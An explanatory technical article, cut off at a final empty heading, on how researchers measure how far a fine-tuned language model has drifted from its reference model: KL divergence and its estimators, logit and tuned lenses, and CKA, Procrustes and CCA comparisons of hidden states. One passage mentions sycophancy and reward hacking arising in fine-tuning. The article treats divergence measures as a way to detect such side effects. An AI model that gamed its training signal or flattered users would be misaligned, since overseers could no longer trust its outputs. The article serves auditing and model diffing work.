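# Measuring how far a fine-tuned language model has moved from its reference model

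## What is being compared, and why reduce it to a number?

Fine-tuning means taking a language model that has learned to predict general text and training it further on a smaller, more specialized dataset. The resulting model has the same structure but slightly different weights (the adjustable numbers that determine what the model computes). It may answer more politely, write better code or refuse certain requests, but it may also behave in ways nobody intended.

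Researchers usually measure the difference between a fine-tuned model and the reference model it started from by running the same texts, called probe inputs, through both. They record what each model computes and calculate how far apart the records are. The result is often a single number, which means little unless the reader knows which texts, records and calculation produced it.

### From text to probabilities

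A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A program, the tokeniser, cuts a text into tokens, and the model replaces each token with a vector, its embedding. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, these vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings information from earlier tokens into the vector of the current one, and a small feed-forward network (the MLP, for multi-layer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position on its own. Both parts add their output to the vector that came in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the step for layer ℓ as

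$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

leaving out a normalisation step that rescales the vectors along the way. Since every layer only adds, the vector after the last layer equals the original embedding plus everything that attention and the MLPs have contributed. This running sum is the residual stream, and its value for one token after a given layer is a hidden state. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, liken the stream to a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and later layers take from it what earlier layers put there.

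To get a prediction, the model multiplies the last hidden state by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is therefore about 2.7 times as probable. The model draws the next token from this distribution, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains. To produce a longer answer, the model repeats this procedure, adding each new token to the input.

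The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. For a text of 100 tokens, it produces 3,200 hidden states, or about 13 million numbers, and a fine-tuned copy produces another 13 million. The most obvious reason to summarize the difference is that nobody can compare that many numbers by eye.

Fine-tuning takes two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts with good answers, and training raises the probability of each token in those answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a reward function (such as a set of software tests or a second model that predicts human preferences) scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Many reinforcement-learning recipes also subtract a penalty that grows as the model's next-token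 probabilities move away from the reference model's. This penalty is usually KL divergence, the average log-ratio of the two distributions. In these recipes, a measure of divergence is part of the training as well as a possible way to inspect the result.

### Why a model and its reference are an easy pair

Outputs are easier to compare than internals because their meaning is fixed. A fine-tuned model and its reference usually share a tokeniser, so the probability that each gives to token number 5,000 concerns the same piece of text. The meaning of a hidden state's coordinates, however, depends on training. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) treat this as the main practical difference between comparing outputs and comparing internals.

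Subtracting one model's hidden states from another's would tell a researcher almost nothing if the two models started from different random weights. One reason is that the models can differ by a rotation of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that such a rotation leaves a model's behaviour unchanged if every matrix that takes input from the stream or adds to it is rotated in the same way. For example, if a hidden state has only two coordinates, (3, 4), rotating it by 90 degrees gives (−4, 3). The model behaves as before, but the distance between the two vectors is about 7.1, more than the length of either.

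In real models the coordinates are less arbitrary than this argument suggests. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, report that individual coordinates do have special significance, and they tentatively attribute this to Adam, the algorithm most developers use to update weights. That still gives no reason to expect coordinate 17 in one model to correspond to coordinate 17 in an unrelated one. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) between residual streams to transfer features between language models of different sizes.

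Fine-tuning avoids most of this because it starts from a copy of the reference model. Before the first update, the two models have identical weights and hidden states, so coordinate 17 of layer 10 means the same thing in both. How long that remains true once training begins is an open question.

Some of the evidence is indirect because it compares sibling models with each other rather than with their parent. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) found that image models trained from the same pretrained weights had similar features, made similar mistakes and lay surprisingly close together in weight space, while models trained from random starts did not. The models that shared pretrained weights also ended up in the same basin, a region of weight space where the training error stays low. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found a weaker pattern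 in language tasks, where models fine-tuned from one pretrained model can end up in a small set of basins. For the distance between a fine-tuned model and its parent, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) cites earlier studies in which fine-tuned models stayed remarkably close to the pretrained weights and some directions tied to behaviour stayed constant between a pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version.

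Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They trained one SAE on a middle layer of the pretrained Mistral-7B and another on the same layer of its chat version, then replaced the chat model's hidden states with each SAE's reconstruction. If fine-tuning had rearranged the residual stream, the pretrained model's SAE should have reconstructed those states poorly. It did nearly as well as the chat model's own SAE, measured by the chat model's prediction error on ordinary text, and the same held for Qwen 1.5 0.5B. The transfer failed on Gemma v1 2B, where the weights of the two versions were unusually far apart. So a fine-tuned model and its reference probably share a coordinate system,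 but it is worth checking this for each pair.

Barez and colleagues warn that the directions representing some features can rotate during fine-tuning, and that current dictionary methods cannot tell a rotated feature from a new one. Plain subtraction has a similar weakness because it counts the rotation as movement even if nothing downstream has changed.

### The choices behind a number

Most measures on hidden states have roughly the same shape. For layer ℓ, take the distance between the two models' hidden states for each probe input x and token position t, and average:

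$$d_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_{x,\,t}\; \mathrm{dist}\big(h^{\mathrm{ref}}_\ell(x,t),\; h^{\mathrm{ft}}_\ell(x,t)\big), \qquad D = A(d_1, \dots, d_L).$$

The list d₁ to d_L is the depth profile, and A is the aggregation rule that turns it into the single number D. Anyone who reports a D has settled seven things: the reference model, the probe inputs, whether both models process the same fixed text or each its own generations, the token positions, the layers, the distance and the aggregation rule. A published value that leaves one of them out is hard to reproduce and harder to compare with anything. (A measure on outputs alone has no need of layers or of an aggregation rule.)

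The reference could be the pretrained model, an instruction-tuned version of it, or the last release, and this choice can determine whether the measured distance rises or falls. For example, if a developer fine-tunes an instruction-tuned model on raw documents and it moves partway back towards the pretrained model, its distance from the instruction-tuned version goes up while its distance from the pretrained one goes down. If a company issues twelve small updates in a year, each can look harmless compared with the one before, even if the total change is large.

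The choice of probe inputs affects which changes can be detected. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) studies narrow fine-tuning, such as training a model on a synthetic false fact or on a game of guessing a taboo word, and describes the resulting behaviour changes as localised. A researcher who probed such a model only with recipes might see very little of the change in its outputs. The format of the text also matters. When Kissane and colleagues switched from general text to about 50 instructions with the chat model's answers, both of their dictionaries reconstructed the hidden states less well, including the one from the chat model.

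When both models process the same fixed text, each hidden state in one model has an obvious counterpart in the other. If each model writes its own continuation, the texts diverge at the first token that differs, and later positions no longer correspond. A common solution is to have one model generate the text and then run both models on it, but the choice of generating model matters. Text from the reference model may never include the situations in which the fine-tuned model now behaves oddly. The fine-tuned model's own text includes them more often, but it changes with every new checkpoint, so checkpoints are no longer compared on the same text.

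The choice of token positions can dominate the result. Attention passes information only forwards, so the last position alone can draw on the whole input, which is a reason to use just that one. Averaging over all positions uses more data but includes a few vectors with extreme lengths. Kissane and colleagues found that these made up fewer than 1% of hidden states. In the pretrained Mistral-7B the share was about 0.19%, with 63% of those at the marker that opens a text and most of the rest at the first line break. The SAE trained on each model reconstructed the other model's extreme vectors so badly that the average error became very large, and the researchers excluded these vectors from most of their analysis. Even two extreme values can change a mean this much. If 998 positions have a squared difference of 1, adding two with a squared difference of 10,000 raises the mean from 1 to about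 21.

A researcher can compare one layer or all of them. The SAE comparison used a middle layer, and other layers might behave differently. The distance can be plain subtraction, the angle between two vectors, or a score such as CKA or Procrustes distance, which compares all the hidden states of a layer together and is unaffected by rotations. The researcher then aggregates the distances across layers, and the result depends on the method. Suppose one four-layer model has distances of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, and another has 0.3 at every layer. Both have moved equally far by the mean, but the first has moved three times as far by the maximum.

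### What people want the number for

One use is to limit change during training, as the KL penalty does. Another is to predict forgetting, the loss of skills that the reference model had. A third is to detect side effects. Barez and colleagues note that many worrying behaviours arise during fine-tuning, including sycophancy and reward hacking (scoring well on the training signal without doing the intended task). Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that standard evaluations test only what their designers thought of, and so miss unexpected differences between model revisions. A divergence measure does not require guessing which behaviour will change, although choosing the probe inputs still involves some guessing.

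The number can also guide model diffing, which *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) defines as the study of how fine-tuning changes a model's representations and internal algorithms. Model diffing tries to identify the particular features that have changed. This takes much more work than calculating a distance, and a depth profile can suggest which layers to start with. The number is also useful to auditors. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the EU's AI Act, American state laws and Chinese rules increasingly require providers to document what changed when they substantially modify a high-risk system.

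These uses have different requirements, and there is no obvious reason why one formula should be best for all of them. A training penalty has to be quick enough to calculate at every step. An alarm has to react to a small change in one part of the model's behaviour. A forecast of forgetting has to track the loss of old skills and can ignore everything else. Someone choosing layers to inspect needs the profile of change across layers, because the aggregated number doesn't show where the change is.

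Much of the confusion around such numbers comes from using one value to judge whether the model changed, how much it changed, and whether the change matters. Any update to the weights changes something, so the useful version of the first question is whether the model changed by more than the difference between two training runs that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the random seed. That difference is the noise floor, and a researcher has to measure it separately.

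Saying how much a model has changed requires a scale. A distance of 5 is large between vectors of length 10 but negligible between vectors of length 500, and the lengths of hidden states vary across layers and models. A doubled value also need not mean twice the change in any sense a user would recognise.

Judging whether the change matters requires measuring the model's behaviour. Ciaperoni and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which three successive versions of a medical assistant recommend urgent care, when it is appropriate, 85%, 90% and 20% of the time. With a threshold of 10 percentage points, the rise from 85% to 90% does not count as a shift, but the fall to 20% does. The threshold depends on the application and on how much harm a missed emergency would do, so comparing hidden states cannot supply it. Ciaperoni and colleagues add that a score like CKA can locate where two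 models diverge without establishing that the divergence is related to the behaviour of interest. Klabunde and colleagues note that models with similar outputs may have dissimilar representations. For an auditor, a false alarm of this kind is less dangerous than a missed change in behaviour. The average difference over thousands of ordinary prompts can stay low even when the answers to a handful of urgent ones have changed completely.

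## How is a difference in outputs measured?

To compare the next-token probabilities of a fine-tuned model and its reference, researchers most often use KL divergence (named after Kullback and Leibler), the average log-ratio of the two distributions. At a single position,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mathrm{ref}\,\|\,\mathrm{ft}) = \sum_i p^{\mathrm{ref}}_i \,\log\frac{p^{\mathrm{ref}}_i}{p^{\mathrm{ft}}_i}.$$

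The formula weights each token's log-ratio by the token's probability under the reference model. The result is zero if the two models assign identical probabilities and positive otherwise. Natural logarithms give a value in nats and base-2 logarithms give bits, with one nat equal to about 1.44 bits. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues, 2025) describes the value in bits as the average number of extra bits needed to compress text from one model with a code designed for the other.

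### The two directions

Swapping the models changes the weights and therefore the value. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the fine-tuned model gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mathrm{ref}\,\|\,\mathrm{ft}) = 0.7\ln\tfrac{0.7}{0.5} + 0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.3} + 0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.2} \approx 0.085 \text{ nats},$$

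$$\mathrm{KL}(\mathrm{ft}\,\|\,\mathrm{ref}) = 0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.7} + 0.3\ln\tfrac{0.3}{0.2} + 0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.1} \approx 0.092 \text{ nats}.$$

The values are close because fine-tuning changed each probability only moderately. They differ more when one model often does something that the other almost never does. Suppose a reference model refuses a certain request with probability 0.999 and otherwise complies, and fine-tuning lowers the probability of refusal to 0.5. KL(ft‖ref) is then 2.76 nats, but KL(ref‖ft) is only 0.69. If fine-tuning instead raises the probability of refusal from 0.5 to 0.999, the two values are swapped. KL(ft‖ref) is therefore more sensitive to new behaviour, and KL(ref‖ft) is more sensitive to behaviour that has disappeared.

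The direction also affects the result when an algorithm minimizes the divergence. Course notes from the University of Edinburgh discuss fitting a simple distribution to one with two peaks. If the average is taken under the two-peaked distribution, the best fit can be centred between the peaks, on implausible values. Averaging under the simple distribution tends to give a more concentrated fit. The KL penalty in reinforcement learning usually has this second form, KL(ft‖ref). Dropping half of the reference model's equally likely answers gives a divergence of only 0.69 nats, but the penalty is heavy for answers the reference model would almost never give.

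### From one token to a whole answer

The same definition works for whole answers if the sum runs over every possible text instead of every token. The chain rule links the two versions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,P_{\mathrm{ft}}) = \sum_{n} \; \mathbb{E}_{y_{<n}\sim \mathrm{ref}} \Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{ref}(\cdot\mid y_{<n})\,\|\,\mathrm{ft}(\cdot\mid y_{<n})\big)\Big].$$

The divergence between two models' answers, KL(ref‖ft), is the sum of their next-token divergences at each position, averaged over preceding text sampled from the reference model. For KL(ft‖ref), the preceding text must be sampled from the fine-tuned model. Averaging next-token KL over a fixed set of documents gives a useful number, but multiplying it by the length of an answer doesn't give the sequence-level KL in either direction.

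Sequence-level KL grows with length. If two models differ by 0.085 nats at every position, the KL over 200-token answers is 17 nats, which means the reference model gives its own answers a probability about 24 million times higher, on (geometric) average, than the fine-tuned model does. A reported KL is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states whether it is per token or per answer.

### Estimating KL from samples

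Summing over the vocabulary gives the exact KL at one position. The same approach doesn't work for whole answers because there are infinitely many possible texts. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* gives the usual shortcut, which is to sample texts from the fine-tuned model, score their tokens under both models, and add up the differences in log-probability for each text. The average over many samples estimates KL(ft‖ref).

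This estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, but individual samples can be far off. In the three-token example, half of the samples from the fine-tuned model are the first token, whose log-ratio is −0.34, while the true KL is 0.092 and KL can't be negative. The typical error of an average over samples shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples.

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared this estimator, which he calls k1, with two alternatives. Let r be the probability of a sample under the other model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. Then

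$$k_1 = -\log r, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac12(\log r)^2, \qquad k_3 = (r-1) - \log r.$$

Adding r − 1 to k1 gives k3. Because r − 1 averages zero, this leaves the average unchanged, and it also cancels much of the noise. In the three-token example, k3 gives 0.06, 0.07 or 0.19 depending on the token, and these average to 0.092. Schulman tested the estimators on two normal distributions with a true KL of 0.005. The standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.42 times for k2 and k3. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the true value would therefore take about 40,000 samples with k1 and about 200 with k3. The bias of k2 was 0.2% in this test, but it rose to 25% when the true KL was 0.5.

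k1 and k3 behave differently on language models than on bell curves. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) fine-tuned a GPT-2 model, already trained on film reviews, to write positive ones. They generated 4,000 continuations for each of 512 short prompts, and the average KL was 6.76 per continuation. With one sample per prompt, the standard deviation of the overall estimate was 0.16 for k1 and 2.54 for k3. The k3 estimate was also too low on average, at 6.28. k3 did worse because of negative reviews, which the fine-tuned model rarely writes. When it does write one, the reference model may give the text a far higher probability, which makes r very large.

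Amini and colleagues propose a different fix based on the chain rule. They still sample texts, but at each position they calculate the exact KL over the whole vocabulary instead of using only the sampled token. The resulting estimate is never negative, and they prove that its variance is never higher than that of k1. In the film-review experiment, the standard deviation fell from 0.16 to 0.11, about the same reduction as doubling the number of samples would give. The extra calculation is small compared with the computation needed to run the models.

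The samples also have to come from the right model. According to PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the documentation for a function that calculates k3, applying k3 to tokens from any other source gives a non-negative number that estimates neither direction of KL. This mistake is easy to make with a fixed set of probe texts, for which the exact sum at each position is safer.

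### Alternatives to KL

Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each model with the average of the two. If m is that average, then

$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\mathrm{ref}\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\mathrm{ft}\,\|\,m).$$

In the three-token example, m is (0.6, 0.25, 0.15) and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.022 nats. Swapping the models doesn't change the result. The value can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, so a few extreme positions can't dominate an average as they can with KL. The disadvantage is that the measure barely responds to further change once the two models give almost all their probability to different tokens.

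Agreement on the top token is the share of positions at which both models have the same most probable token. It is easy to explain, and it matters directly if the model always outputs its most probable token. However, it ignores most of the distribution. The models in the three-token example agree on the top token even though its probability fell from 0.7 to 0.5. A change from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51) counts as a full disagreement, although its KL is less than 0.001 nats.

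A researcher can also measure the distance between the two models' logits, the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so it makes sense to subtract the mean from each model's logits first. Otherwise, adding 10 to all three logits of one model in the example could raise the distance from 0.87 to 17.8 without changing the output. Logit distance also gives every token equal weight. If a token's probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million, its logit rises by about 6.9 relative to the others, but it contributes less than 0.00001 nats to KL. Most users wouldn't notice such a change, although distances of this kind matter in theorems about when similar outputs imply similar representations.

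### How far public models move

A KL divergence of 0.4 is hard to interpret without other values to compare it with. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) provides these values by measuring many kinds of change in the same way. For fine-tuning, the study used 66 pairs of public models, each made up of a fine-tuned model and the base model named in its Hugging Face description. It excluded models that merge several bases.

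The measurement follows the method of Oyama and colleagues. It starts with 10,000 passages from the Pile, a large public text collection, with an average length of about 972 bytes. Each model reads each passage, and the researchers record the log-probability ℓ(x) that it gives to the whole passage x. They limit the lowest 2% of these values so that a few very improbable passages don't dominate. They then estimate the divergence between two models from how much the difference in log-probability varies across passages:

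$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\,\operatorname{Var}_x\big[\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(x) - \ell_{\mathrm{ft}}(x)\big].$$

Finally, they divide by the average passage length and convert the result to bits per byte. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens lets them compare models with different tokenisers. The method also takes little compute, because each model processes the passages only once, however many other models they compare it with.

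| What differs between the two models | Median (bits per byte) | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 training steps, late in pretraining | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| Random seed in pretraining | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.007 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Rounding the weights to 8 bits | 0.44 | 0.80 | 1.9 |
| Random pairs of the same model type | 0.95 | 2.8 | 6.4 |
| Random pairs across all types | 2.2 | 5.3 | 8.8 |

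At the median, a fine-tuned model is less than half as far from its base as two random models of the same type (such as Llama 2 or Mistral) are from each other. The mean of 1.5 is almost four times the median because a few models moved much further from their bases than the rest. In Oyama and colleagues' data, the distance from Llama 3 8B is 0.010 bits per byte for one version fine-tuned on preference data, 0.206 for a medical version and 0.330 for a general assistant. The seed comparison used models pretrained from scratch, so 0.12 isn't the noise floor for two runs of fine-tuning.

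The ranking of these values is probably more reliable than their absolute size. The variance formula assumes that both models are close to the true distribution of the passages, which is doubtful for a model trained to chat. Across 287 models that share a tokeniser, Oyama and colleagues found a correlation of 0.904 between the formula's values and a token-level estimate, though they note that the token-level estimate tends to be too high. The correlation would be the same if every value from the formula were doubled, so it doesn't confirm their absolute size. In a separate test on Llama 2 7B and its chat version, the token-level estimate had a correlation of 0.893 with the exact next-token KL.

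The median for rounding weights to 8 bits is slightly above the median for fine-tuning. This is another reason for caution, because developers routinely round weights this way to save memory and expect the model to behave almost as before. A value of 0.44 is also more than half of the 0.71 bits per byte that Kishino and colleagues estimate as the entropy of the passages, which is roughly the minimum needed to encode them. Either rounding changes models more than most developers assume, or the estimated difference is too high for these pairs. The two medians also come from different sets of models, so they don't show that rounding generally changes a model more than fine-tuning does.

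Because the estimate is a variance, it also misses any change that is the same for every passage. If fine-tuning made every passage less probable by the same factor, the differences in log-probability would all be equal and the estimated KL would be zero. Oyama and colleagues keep the average log-probability as a separate quantity, and anyone using this method to look for side effects should check that average as well as the estimated KL.

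### Reading predictions from earlier layers

Output divergence measures only what comes out of the last layer. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, extends it to earlier ones. It takes the hidden state after layer ℓ and skips all the remaining layers, applying only the model's final normalisation step and its unembedding matrix W:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

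A researcher can apply a model's final normalization and unembedding matrix to the hidden state at any layer, because every hidden state in the residual stream has the same number of dimensions. This gives a next-token distribution for each layer, so the researcher can calculate the KL divergence between a fine-tuned model and its reference layer by layer. At the last layer, this value equals the ordinary output divergence.

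The values at other layers are hard to interpret. Kishino and colleagues applied the logit lens to 50 models and measured the KL between each layer and the next in the same model. The median was 3.0 bits per byte, with a standard deviation of 13. Replacing a model with a random one of any type gave a median of 2.2, so moving up a single layer typically changed the prediction more. The pattern across layers also depends on the model. In Llama 2 7B, the KL was 0.61 between the first two layers, 1.6 in the middle and 1.3 between the last two. In a version of Mistral 7B, the corresponding values were 2.4, 5.7 and 8.6.

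Much of this variation is probably an artefact of the logit lens. *LLM Microscope* (2025) explains that pretraining doesn't usually teach a model to make its intermediate hidden states readable by the unembedding matrix, so these states often don't match the matrix in size or direction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the typical result in early layers as gibberish or a nearly even spread over many tokens. Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens also systematically gives too much probability to certain tokens until the very end of the network. *FlexModel* (2023) adds that the method doesn't work well across different architectures.

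Some of these errors may cancel when the lens misfits both models in the same way, as it often should for a fine-tuned model and its reference, but others won't. If fine-tuning changes an early hidden state in a direction that doesn't affect the unembedding matrix's output, the lens shows no difference, even if later layers use that change to produce a different answer. Fine-tuning can also change the unembedding matrix. If the researcher then uses each model's own matrix, the lens shows a difference at layer 5 even when the hidden states there are identical. Using the reference model's matrix for both models avoids this, but the value at the last layer then no longer equals the actual divergence between the models' outputs.

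Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens reduces the mismatch. For each layer, they train an affine map that minimizes the KL between the layer's prediction and the model's final output. On BLOOM 560M, a small open model, the tuned lens predicted text substantially better than the logit lens. Kishino and colleagues say their shallow-layer values are very noisy and suggest the tuned lens as a remedy, but few trained ones are publicly available. Comparing two models also requires choosing whether to train a separate lens for each, which could hide part of the change because each lens learns to correct for its own model's hidden states.

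### How the probe inputs decide the answer

All of these measures average over some set of inputs. When Kishino and colleagues drew a fresh sample of 10,000 passages from the same collection, the KL values between checkpoints of one model correlated at 0.99 with the original values. They did not test other kinds of text, and a chat model might look much further from its base on conversations than on passages from the Pile.

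In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that common reinforcement-learning methods calculate their KL penalty on prompts from the current task. The penalty can stay low while the model's answers on earlier tasks drift, because the average includes no prompts from those tasks. In their experiments on models that process both images and text, the penalty didn't stop the models from losing earlier skills.

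Even a perfectly representative set of prompts can hide a serious change. Suppose a fine-tuned model differs from its reference by 5 nats on one prompt in 10,000 and by 0.001 nats on all the others. The average is

$$0.0001 \times 5 + 0.9999 \times 0.001 \approx 0.0015 \text{ nats}.$$

If a fine-tuned model differs from its reference by 5 nats on one prompt in 10,000 and by 0.001 nats on the rest, the average difference is 0.0015 nats, the same as for a model that differs by 0.0015 nats on every prompt. A random sample of 1,000 prompts would probably miss the change, because it has only about a 10% chance of including an affected prompt. The sample average is 0.001 nats with no affected prompts and 0.006 nats with one. Reporting the largest value alongside the average would make an affected prompt obvious, but only if the sample contains one. An auditor who already suspects which prompts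 are affected can choose a set in which they make up half, and the average for the same two models is then 2.5 nats.

Averaging over tokens can hide a change in the same way. Suppose the KL between the two models is 5 nats at the first token of an answer, because one is about to refuse and the other to comply. If both are then given the same fixed refusal, their predictions for the rest of it may be almost identical. With a KL of 0.01 nats at each of the other 199 tokens, the average is about 0.035 nats per token. The KL at the first token measures this kind of change much better than the average does.

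## How is a difference at a single layer measured?

Researchers measure how much a layer's hidden states have changed by comparing them directly between the two models. They can compare each hidden state with its counterpart in the other model, or compare how the two models arrange many inputs relative to one another. A measure that passes through the output head, such as the logit lens, shows how easily one can recover an answer from a layer. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this is different from how much the hidden states there have changed.

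### Comparing each hidden state with its counterpart

Suppose both models process the same text. Let h be the reference model's hidden state at one layer and token position, and h′ the fine-tuned model's hidden state at the same place. The two most common distances are cosine distance and relative L2 distance:

$$d_{\cos} = 1-\frac{h\cdot h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|}, \qquad d_{L2} = \frac{\|h'-h\|}{\|h\|}.$$

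Cosine distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way, 1 if they are perpendicular and 2 if they are opposite, and it ignores their lengths. Relative L2 distance is the length of the difference between the vectors as a fraction of the original vector's length, and it is 0 only if the two vectors are identical. If fine-tuning doubles a hidden state without changing its direction, the cosine distance is 0 and the relative L2 distance is 1.

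It isn't obvious whether such a doubling should count as a difference. Most transformers normalise the residual stream before each attention or MLP step, so the next step computes the same output from a doubled vector. But that output is then half as large relative to the stream it is added to, so the doubling does have some effect on later layers.

The shift of the mean is the distance between the two models' average hidden states:

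$$s = \big\|\operatorname{mean}(h') - \operatorname{mean}(h)\big\|.$$

This ignores any change that cancels out across inputs. If fine-tuning moves half of the hidden states to the left and the other half equally far to the right, the mean stays where it was. The shift is most useful alongside L2 distance, because the two fit together exactly. If δ is the difference h′ − h, then

$$\operatorname{mean}\|\delta\|^2 = \|\operatorname{mean}\,\delta\|^2 + \operatorname{mean}\|\delta - \operatorname{mean}\,\delta\|^2.$$

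The average squared movement of the hidden states is the sum of two parts. The first is the squared length of the mean shift, which comes from adding one fixed vector to every hidden state. The second is the variance of the movement across inputs. If the average squared movement is 25 and the mean has shifted by 4, the fixed vector accounts for 16 of the 25, or 64%.

Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) give an idea of typical values in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a model with 36 layers, on updates to cancer guidelines, writing the same updates as four kinds of exam question. They used LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. They then recorded the last token's hidden state at every layer for 1,992 cancer cases. Averaged over the layers, the relative L2 distance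 from the original model was between 0.039 and 0.055, depending on the question format, which means fine-tuning moved the hidden state by about 4–6% of its length on average. At the final layer, the distance was between 0.097 and 0.127, or about 10–13%.

### Comparing the arrangement of many inputs

The other measures start with a matrix for each model, X for the reference model and Y for the fine-tuned one. Each row is the hidden state for one input, so N inputs and D dimensions give an N × D matrix. In the formulas below, X and Y are centred, so each column has mean zero.

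Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment) begins by taking the dot product of every pair of rows within a model. This gives each model an N × N table, K = XXᵀ for the reference and L = YYᵀ for the fine-tuned model, whose entries show how similarly the model represents each pair of inputs. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}^2}\sqrt{\sum_{ij}L_{ij}^2}} = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

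(The Frobenius norm, marked F, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.) Rotating or reflecting all of one model's hidden states leaves every dot product unchanged, so it doesn't affect CKA. Multiplying them all by the same number doesn't affect it either, and centring removes any shift of the mean. A CKA of 1 therefore means that the representation is unchanged except for a possible rotation, reflection, uniform rescaling or shift, although *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes* treats it as meaning that fine-tuning left the representation unchanged.

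Orthogonal Procrustes distance looks for the rotation or reflection Q that brings one matrix as close as possible to the other, and measures what is left:

$$d_{\mathrm{Proc}} = \min_{Q}\|XQ - Y\|_F = \sqrt{\|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\,\|X^\top Y\|_*}.$$

The last norm is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. Rotations and reflections don't change this distance, and neither do shifts if the matrices are centred. Uniform rescaling does change it, unless the researcher first scales both matrices to the same magnitude.

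Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the columns of X and a weighted sum of the columns of Y that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. Applying an invertible linear map to X or Y doesn't change the result, even if the map stretches a single direction a thousandfold. Klabunde and colleagues recount a disagreement over whether this is desirable. Raghu and colleagues argued that it is, because a following linear layer could reverse any such map. Kornblith and colleagues replied that linear maps affect training, and that CCA fails when there are more dimensions than inputs, because any two matrices of full rank then count as equivalent. With 1,000 inputs and 4,096 dimensions, for example, CCA would find no difference between a fine-tuned model and almost any other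 model.

Raghu and colleagues' version, SVCCA, keeps only the directions that account for most of the variance (usually 99%) before applying CCA. Kornblith and colleagues proposed CKA for neural networks in 2019, and several 2026 studies of fine-tuning still use it.

Finally, a researcher can measure the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs in each model, then correlate the two lists of distances. Neuroscientists call this representational similarity analysis. With Euclidean distances and a correlation coefficient, the result doesn't change if either model's activations are rotated, shifted or uniformly rescaled. The original version from neuroscience used the correlation between two inputs' activations instead of Euclidean distance, so its result does change under rotation.

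The choice of rows can matter as much as the choice of formula. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes* uses one row per token, while Huang and colleagues use one row per text. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) compared translation models fine-tuned for different languages. At layer 36, the CKA between them was often above 0.95 on the source side but fell below 0.20 in some cases on the target side.

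### Four points in the plane

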